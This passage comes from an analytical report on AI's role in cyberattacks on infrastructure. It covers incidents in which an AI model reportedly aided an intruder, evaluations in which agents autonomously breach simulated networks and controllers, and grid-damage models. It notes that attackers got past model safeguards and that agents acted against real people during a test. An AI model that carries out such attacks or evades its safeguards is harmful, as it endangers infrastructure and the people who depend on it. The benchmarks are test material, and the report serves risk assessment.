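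Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* quotes a government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Still, staff needed four days to restore it, far longer than Ukrainian crews needed in 2015. The difference may reflect the owner's resources more than the attackers' skill. The owner of an idle generator has less reason to hurry than a distributor with hundreds of thousands of customers without power, which sends out every crew it has.

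*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports the energy minister's statement. Officials have released nothing about how the attackers got in, so any claim that AI helped is speculation.

**Supermarket freezers.** On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers triggered long defrost cycles in the fridges and freezers of French supermarkets, heating some to 50°C. They had reached the refrigeration controllers over the internet. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors counted about 700 victims. On 2 November, a smaller wave hit stores in several other countries, including more than 50 stores in Belgium.

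The head of Intermarché, one of the chains, said losses across France could reach tens of millions of euros in a day, according to National Herald's *Fridges reach 50°C as cyberattack hits hundreds of French supermarkets*. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that Intermarché's owner expected its own losses to be several million euros. An Intermarché in Normandy threw away €3,000 of food and had its equipment running again later that day, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

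If all 700 stores had lost as much as the one in Normandy, the total would be €2.1 million. A national loss of €20 million would require an average of about €29,000 per store. That is possible for large shops that lost all their frozen stock and some equipment, but nobody has published a full count. Prosecutors said the attack had caused some fires, but Intermarché's owner knew of none at its own stores.

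France later blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to NDTV. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence of AI in the French attack, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it did not know whether AI was used in the November wave.

More suggestive evidence appeared in December. The Israeli news site Ynet, in *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, summarises reports that CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group tied to the Guards, had built AI models into its attack systems. Researchers suspect the group was involved in both European waves. They also found possible links between its tools and servers running Claude, but have not shown that the model was used in the attacks.

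Earlier attacks very similar to the French one suggest that AI was not necessary for it. Martin and Hindustan Times both report that hackers attacked supermarkets in Russia and Israel through Danfoss refrigeration controllers in 2022, when language models could offer an attacker little help. Danfoss, a Danish company, also made many of the controllers in the French attack. The security company Claroty published research on weaknesses in Danfoss systems in August 2026, so attackers that autumn could start from public information, though AI may have saved them time.

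### What AI changed

AI seems to help most with attacks of moderate difficulty. The Monterrey attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it. A specialist quoted by Sabin says attackers used to need the device itself, or long hours with its manuals, to target it successfully. The five US agencies believe that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment.

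Some attacks on physical systems have required little skill. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes how attackers took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water station in November 2023. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password, reportedly 1111. US agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including 34 at water and wastewater systems. An attack like Stuxnet requires far more engineering knowledge, and no public case shows AI supplying it.

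**Speed.** At Monterrey, Claude identified the server within hours of entering the office network. It wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line program. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. This estimate is an expert judgement, since no comparable attacker did the same job without AI.

Faster programming does not necessarily make the whole operation fast. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months preparing systems that could reach several manufacturers' controllers, change their instructions and falsify the readings that operators see. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, also describes the water attacks as taking months to prepare. If the group did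 use AI, it still prepared for about three times as long as the attackers in Ukraine are known to have spent inside the distributors' networks.

The change in the **number of targets** is the hardest to measure. The 2023 attacks compromised at least 75 controllers, while those of July 2026 targeted more than 100 facilities. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some of the July attempts may have failed and one facility can have several controllers. The war with Iran also gave attackers a new motive, which could explain an increase even if AI played no part.

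A large number of affected systems is, by itself, poor evidence that an attack used AI. NotPetya spread to companies around the world by copying itself, and a simple script can change the same setting on 700 identical freezers. AI would help more where each site differs, because it could adapt the attack to unfamiliar equipment. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* reports that the French attackers compromised four families of controllers. AI could have helped them handle that variety, but people could also have managed it with many months of preparation.

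### What AI did not change

Most of these attacks depended on equipment that strangers could reach over the internet. A researcher at the security company Forescout counted nearly 5,000 exposed Danfoss systems in the week before the November freezer attacks, three weeks after the French attack made headlines. Rapid7, another security company, counted nearly 1,000 after the November attacks. The two companies may count differently, so the drop could be smaller than it looks. Owners keep the connections because technicians use them to check hundreds of stores remotely.

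Most of the compromised French systems were also models that no longer received security updates, according to Danfoss. Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* quotes a security executive who said the attackers had not needed a previously unknown flaw to break in. If that is right, an AI that is very good at finding new flaws would have added little. However, Outlook India notes that nobody has publicly established the exact method, so the executive's claim may be premature.

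Weak passwords also remain common. Hammer reports that over 70% of the water systems the US environmental regulator inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 violated basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed a default password, and others had one login for the whole staff. At Monterrey, by contrast, a single password that Claude could not guess kept the attacker out of the control interface.

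Attackers also have to understand the process they want to disrupt. For simple processes, this is hardly an obstacle. Heating a freezer will obviously spoil the food, and in January 2024 attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes after guessing a password. Neither required the kind of knowledge that went into Stuxnet. But in a chemical plant, an attacker would need to know which combination of valve settings is dangerous and how to reach it before the protection system reacts.

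Attackers appear to be working on this problem, since the agencies behind the August advisory believe they were reading data from controllers to learn about their targets. AI may make such research quicker. Ynet reports that Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of its own research on refrigeration systems in 28 minutes. But this was a laboratory result on equipment Claroty had already studied, and finding flaws in a controller is different from knowing how to make a whole plant fail.

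### The interests of those who report attacks

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Dragos, which sells monitoring for OT networks, concluded from the Monterrey case that prevention alone will become less effective and that owners also need such monitoring. The advice may be sound, but at Monterrey a preventive measure, a password, stopped the attempt on the control interface. SecurityWeek's account relies on Dragos' report, so it is not independent confirmation.

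The same difficulty affects news coverage. Sabin's article quotes specialists from five security companies about the threat. Even the government's advisory lists products from Dragos, Claroty and Nozomi Networks as examples of suitable monitoring tools, with a note that this is not an endorsement. Readers cannot ignore these sources, because few people outside the industry have both the skill to analyse an attack and access to the victim's computers.

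Companies that sell security services do not always exaggerate the threat from AI. Dragos also reported that AI had given the Monterrey attacker no new methods for attacking industrial equipment, and that attackers were not yet using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. According to Hindustan Times, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. These statements are more credible because more alarming ones would probably have sold more services. AI companies have mixed motives too. In its disclosure, Anthropic warned of a real danger but also presented itself as a company that detects misuse of its models.

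Victims often have good reasons not to disclose attacks. British officials have not identified the power plant, and the government source quoted by Ynetnews said the plant was far too small to fall under the rules that require important generators to report cyber attacks. Similar attacks on other small generators could therefore go unreported, along with any evidence that the attackers used AI.

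## Controlled tests of AI as a cyber attacker

In a controlled test, researchers know which model acted, what it started with and how often it succeeded, whereas investigators of a real attack have to infer what AI contributed from whatever files and records survive. In 2026 tests, AI agents working without human help took over a weakly protected simulated office network in April and a much better protected one by December. Nobody was defending these networks while the agents worked, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would fare against an alert security team. Other researchers gave agents access to real industrial controllers attached to simulated processes, and the agents achieved the intended harmful effect in just under a third of runs.

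### How a cyber range is scored

Testers used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, moved on to cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, were too simple and rarely represented the monitoring that defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Models have also become good at the puzzles. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level one. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

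A range tests whether a model can carry out many such steps in a row. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Its designers divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network. Its score is the number of steps it completes, and a run counts as a solve only if the model completes all 32. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

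Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a chain this long. A model that got through each step 96.3% of the time would complete all 32 in only 30% of runs. At 98.4% per step, it would complete them in 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry the ones it fails. But it helps explain how the share of completed runs can rise from zero to nearly all within months, even if the model's skill improves gradually.

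### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to solve The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

The network was an easy target because it had no defensive software, nobody was monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The designers had also built in a route to the goal. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it a way in.

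AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure does not show how well the model could handle industrial equipment.

That changed within weeks, when AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

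Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three solves in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three solves versus six would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because a single solve shows that a model can complete the task.

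Cooling Tower is also the more relevant of the two ranges for safety-critical equipment, because it includes the move from office IT into OT, which the Monterrey intruder failed to make in January. A few months later, a model sometimes got through a simulated network of this kind on its own, although the network had no active defences.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The goal was administrative control of the research section, and the designers planted no route to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre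 (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The times and costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

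| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result puts its true success rate on this range above 78%, with 95% confidence.

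Given only the objective, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a solution already existed for the models to find. The low cost is just as important for estimating the threat. At $168 a run, an attacker who had the same model with its safeguards off could try 100 networks of this size for less than $17,000.

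AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so an ordinary customer who asked for the same attack should get a refusal or attract the company's attention. But the attackers in the 2025 spying campaign got past a model's safeguards.

A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach internal systems directly, when they were supposed to break into the outer machines first, though they still had no passwords. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network in the next version. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, and this one got past a review by specialists who were trying to build a secure network.

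Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, and no human or AI responded to alarms while the models worked. How much this matters depends on when an attack starts and when a company's security staff work. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would finish before 9:30 the next morning. A company whose security staff work only office hours might notice nothing until the attack was nearly over, while a team on duty all night would have 15 hours to notice something and disconnect the affected machines.

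Other features made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It lacked software updates from September 2026 onward, and AISI had turned off one layer of Windows security that did not work well inside the simulation. The range was also small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. A larger network could be harder or easier to attack, since it gives an intruder more to search but also more old and forgotten machines to exploit.

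Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also observed that the range may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies on their own. Both judgements seem right. The test does not settle whether the best-defended companies are safe, but it gives owners of ordinary networks good reason to worry.

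### Why an accepted command is not physical harm

An intruder who controls an office network must still reach the equipment to damage it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the last part of that path, from reaching a programmable logic controller (PLC) to causing a lasting physical effect. The study connected each of four commercial PLCs to each of four simplified computer simulations of industrial processes, for 16 combinations. Because the controllers were real, the agents had to deal with each manufacturer's own way of communicating, but no actual pump or valve could break.

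Each agent started with network access to the controller, a description of the process, and a harmful goal. It could see how part of the simulated process responded, but it had no information about how the controller's program worked or what each stored value controlled. The 240 runs used five language models and lasted about half an hour on average.

Zhou and colleagues scored the runs from independent recordings of the network traffic, the controller and the process, rather than from the agents' own reports. The table shows how far the runs got.

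| Furthest point reached | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never got a valid reading from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Got a reading, but changed nothing that the process uses | 5 | 2% |
| Changed a value that the process uses, but did not sustain the harmful goal | 62 | 26% |
| Sustained the harmful goal | 75 | 31% |

Many runs failed because the agent never communicated with the controller. Of the 142 runs in which it did, 137 changed something that affected the process, so finding a relevant value was rarely the obstacle. Only 55% of those 137 runs sustained the effect.

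A controller can accept an intruder's command without any harm following. Suppose an intruder changes the stored speed of a pump in a water plant. The plant's PLC repeats its control loop continuously, so if its program recalculates the speed from the water level in every cycle, it will overwrite the change almost immediately. If the stored value only appears in a monthly report, changing it doesn't affect the water. If the change does slow the pump, the tank may take an hour to run low, which leaves time for the controls or an operator to correct the problem.

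A test that counted accepted commands as successes would therefore have overstated the danger. In PLCBench, 62 runs changed a value that mattered but did not reach the goal. Those runs were not necessarily harmless, because a brief disturbance can spoil a batch of product or make a machine shut down.

Even the 75 successful runs did not cause a disaster, only a dangerous condition that lasted for a set time in a simulation. At a refinery, that condition should trigger the protection system, but at a small waterworks without a full protection system, it might continue until someone noticed it.

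The 31% also applies only to an attacker who has already reached the controller. If an agent had a one-in-three chance of getting that far, its overall chance would be about 10%. But strangers can reach thousands of controllers over the internet, and an attacker targeting one of those starts almost where these agents did. The figure is also an average across five models, so the best model did at least that well. Each of the 16 combinations of controller and process had at least one successful run, which suggests that no manufacturer's equipment was immune.

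Agents did better when they could see more of the process. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, 64% reached the goal when the agent could see more, compared with 44% when it could see less. This result shows how attackers could benefit from the data they were reportedly reading from Siemens controllers in August 2026. It also suggests that owners should protect plant readings as well as controls.

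### Substations and specialised tools

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on digital substations, where the relays and breakers of the power grid communicate over a standard network. Of the 81 tasks, 30 involved reading configuration files, 30 analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 acting on a live simulated device. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best of the five models, getting 86.4% of tasks correct. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, got 76.6%.

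Most of the models handled the files well but had much more trouble with the live devices. Keppler and colleagues then compared how agents performed with only general programming tools and with added tools written for substations.

| Model | Live tasks with general tools only | Live tasks with substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 57% |
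| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26% | 82% |

These models could use substation terminology but often could not write correct messages to a device. The specialised tools largely fixed this, even for open-weight models. One skilled person can write such tools and share them, so the low scores in the middle column are less reassuring than they look. Newer models may not need to be given such tools, since the Astra models built their own in Zero Energy.

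Keppler and colleagues also write that agents did badly on the most serious tasks, such as disabling a protective function. GPT-5.1 scored 98% with the substation tools, so most of these failures probably came from the other models or from runs without the tools.

CritBench counts a task as a success once the simulated device changes state, for example when a breaker opens. PLCBench would require the effect on the process to last. On a real grid, an opened breaker can cut off customers, but crews may restore power within hours, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. A high CritBench score is therefore evidence that a model could start an outage, but very little evidence of how long the outage would last or how far it would spread.

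### What AI adds to a person

These tests measure what a model does alone, not how much it helps a person, which is known as uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of uplift that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, but no expert attackers, and half had access to AI models. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete cyber operation.

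AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. These differences were generally not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain them.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. With about 78 people in each group, and about half of them completing a task, a difference must reach roughly 16 percentage points to be distinguished from chance. The threshold was higher for novices, who were only part of the sample. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, because novices far outnumber experts. The trial is better evidence on the harder chains, where it shows that the AI of the time did not enable people with modest skills to carry out a difficult attack.

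AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it taught them some basics or encouraged them to keep going. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. These figures may understate the benefit because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish instead of giving up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed.

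Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. An attacker using an open-weight model would probably face fewer refusals.

The main limitation of the RAND trial is the age of its models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All are older than Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones alone. A novice using the older models had to understand each answer, apply it correctly and know what to ask next, whereas an agent that completes the whole chain needs only an objective from its user. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models help human attackers, so the RAND trial should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

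### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June.

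| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on this one benchmark, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run.

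Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, about five months before Kimi K3. The most reliable American models now solve the range in six or seven of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 is further behind in reliability than in the date of its first success. That lower reliability may not matter much to an attacker who can tolerate nine failures in ten attempts.

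The comparison also overstates the danger of the American models relative to Kimi K3, because the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone who cannot get past the safeguards on a stronger closed model, a weaker model that will attempt the attacks may be more useful.

AISI had looked at the same question earlier that month using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed during the year, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). By December the NCSC, citing AISI, estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to six months and expected them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Since GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November, that lag would have them catch up between March and May. Operators of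 industrial equipment, who often install fixes slowly, would have little time to prepare.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI uses a separate set of short, self-contained tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. For each model, it calculates a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years.

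In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the revised one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond even the faster trend. A time horizon that started at Sonnet 4.5's level and doubled every 4.7 months would still have been under an hour in May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a new, even faster trend.

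The 4.7-month figure is reasonably robust for the period it covers. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research group METR's results for software tasks implied a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If the experts overestimated how long the long tasks take, the models' progress would look faster than it was.

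A bigger problem is that the test is now too easy for the models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it cannot distinguish a model that could manage 15-hour tasks from one that could manage 100-hour tasks. If AISI removed the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Harder ranges have been the main evidence of progress since May, but three ranges of different difficulty do not provide a doubling time.

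### What the tests overstate and understate

Defenders are the most important thing missing from AISI's ranges. As an invented example, suppose a model solves The Last Ones in 60% of runs without defenders, and a security team is then added that has a 5% chance of catching and removing it at each of the 32 steps. The model would complete the range in only about 12% of runs, or about 43% if the team's chance at each step were 1%. A model that knew someone was watching might act more cautiously, but the example shows that even moderately good monitoring could matter more than a large difference in the attacker's skill.

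Results on simulated networks may also not carry over to software that real companies depend on. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, addresses this by testing the model on real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The ratings are clearly rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The tests still confirm that GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement, but it failed many of these challenges after a perfect record on Zero Energy.

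In its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI notes that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on several cyber benchmarks and whose launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage. It is weaker evidence that the models' cyber abilities are harmless, because public models have safeguards, attackers need time to adopt new tools, and victims often do not disclose attacks.

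Other features of the tests make the models look less capable than they are. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Larger budgets, better supporting software or a skilled person steering the agent could all improve them. AISI also kept the internet off during those runs, a sensible precaution after agents in an earlier test acted against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A real attacker could let an agent look up documentation for unfamiliar equipment, as Claude did at Monterrey.

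Time limits probably lower the industrial results especially. The PLCBench agents had about half an hour on average with a controller they had never seen, and the rules barred them from managing the controller or leaving a program running to maintain the effect. An attacker as patient as CyberAv3ngers could buy the same model of controller, practise on it and discard every approach that failed before attacking a real plant.

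Ranges can also be harder to break into than the real systems that most need protection. AISI built Zero Energy to resist attack and had specialists check the design, but inspectors have found American water systems still using default passwords.

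## How much damage an AI-enabled cyber attack could do

A cyber attack on the US power grid that left 100 million people without electricity for a week would cause about $100 billion of damage, according to Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Centre for the Governance of AI, July 2026). No recorded attack on a grid has come close to that size, so researchers have to combine what they know about power cuts with assumptions about attackers. Attackers would need far less knowledge of industrial equipment to use a worm like NotPetya, which destroys data on office computers and could cause losses of $10 billion or more.

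### How a damage model is built

Modellers usually begin with the attacker, because the attacker's resources limit everything else. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI study, uses a five-level scale based on RAND's work. The counts in the last column come from a small survey and are rough.

| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Number of such attackers |
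|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days, $1,000 | About 1 million |
| 2 | Individual professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Well-known criminal group | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | States such as Iran and North Korea | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10–50 |
| 5 | The United States, China, Russia | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | About 5 |

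The modeller then estimates what the attacker can do, how many sites it can disable, how many people lose power and for how long, and what each day without power costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a case in which a level 4 attacker wants to be able to switch off part of the US grid during a future crisis. The attacker moves from office IT into operational technology and cuts off about one million customers. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that the United States would certainly retaliate.

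AI mainly affects the early steps of an attack. It could let a level 2 hacker do what used to take a level 3 group, or let the same team attack more sites. It has much less effect on how many homes a substation supplies or how long a replacement transformer takes to arrive.

### The $100 billion blackout

GovAI chose a damage threshold that matters to AI companies. Halstead and Righetti note that OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage, while California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $1 billion.

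A $100 billion loss from 100 million people going without power for seven days works out to about $143 per person per day. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports that Dragos and the consultancy Brattle put the cost of an outage affecting 100,000 customers at nearly $39 million a day. That is nearly $390 per customer per day. If each customer represents two and a half people, it is about $156 per person, which is close to the first figure.

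Assuming a constant daily cost is a simplification. Daily losses may rise as backup generators run out of fuel and water tanks empty, or fall as people adapt and businesses make up lost sales.

GovAI calls this blackout about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyber attack on a grid. A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that figure. GovAI's blackout amounts to 16.8 billion person-hours, while the Ukraine attack cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 1.35 million customer-hours.

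| Assumption about Ukraine in 2015 | Person-hours lost | GovAI's blackout is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One person per customer, six hours each | 1.35 million | 12,400 |
| 2.5 people per customer, six hours each | 3.4 million | 5,000 |
| 2.5 people per customer, three hours each | 1.7 million | 10,000 |

The claim holds under all three assumptions, but a more recent case could narrow the gap. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* says US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. If, say, one million people lost power for six hours, the factor would fall to 2,800, and GovAI's scenario would still be far larger than any attack so far.

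GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. In both cases, the main constraint is organising attacks that combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single difficult technical step that an AI model might suddenly become able to do.

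Attackers can already reach dozens of sites, but causing lasting harm at many sites at once is harder. In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, yet nobody lost power. The AI agents in PLCBench succeeded just under a third of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have to reach about 160 undefended controllers to succeed at 50.

An attack also becomes harder to keep secret as the number of targets grows. If an attacker has to stay hidden at 50 sites for six months, and each site has a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the chance that none of them discovers it is only about 0.2%. One discovery might not end the attack, but it could if the victim quickly warned the other sites.

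### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a similar disaster in more detail. In its scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power. Power returns to about half the affected area within three days, but some places wait weeks. The report also models a longer outage and an extreme version.

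| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average days without power | Direct losses | Lost economic output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The longer version totals about 750 million person-days, close to GovAI's 700 million. Direct losses come to $173 per person-day in all three versions, compared with GovAI's $143. US prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so the gap is wider in today's money.

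The last column shows that damage estimates depend heavily on which losses modellers count, so a threshold in dollars means little unless it specifies the losses it covers. Lost output over five years, including effects on suppliers and customers elsewhere, comes to about $700 to $800 per person-day without power. By that measure, a power cut affecting 100 million people and lasting about a day and a half would cause $100 billion of damage.

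The length of an outage matters as much as the number of targets. The first two versions of the Lloyd's scenario damage the same number of generators, but the longer outage more than doubles the losses. Part of the delay occurs because power companies hesitate to reconnect undamaged generators until they know what destroyed the others. Replacing equipment could take longer still. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) notes that the United States cannot make the transformers used on its highest-voltage lines.

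The scenario also depends on poor communication between companies. Some notice odd network traffic months before the attack but take it for a fault, and they don't tell each other because they worry about their reputations. The attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays prevent damage at 57% of them. Better sharing of warnings or more reliable relays could therefore make the blackout much smaller.

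Lloyd's describes the scenario as improbable and not a prediction, but says such an event falls within the one-in-200-year risk that insurers must be able to survive. This is an expert judgement, because no comparable attack has happened and so its frequency can't be calculated.

For comparison, Lloyd's cites research suggesting that ordinary power interruptions cost the US economy about $96 billion a year (plausible range $36 billion to $156 billion). Interruptions of five minutes or less account for two-thirds of this. The economy can evidently absorb losses on this scale when they are spread across the year and the country. A blackout that concentrated such losses in one region would also stop water pumps and hospital equipment. Lloyd's expects deaths from heat, accidents and failed backup generators, which estimates of financial damage can leave out.

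### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

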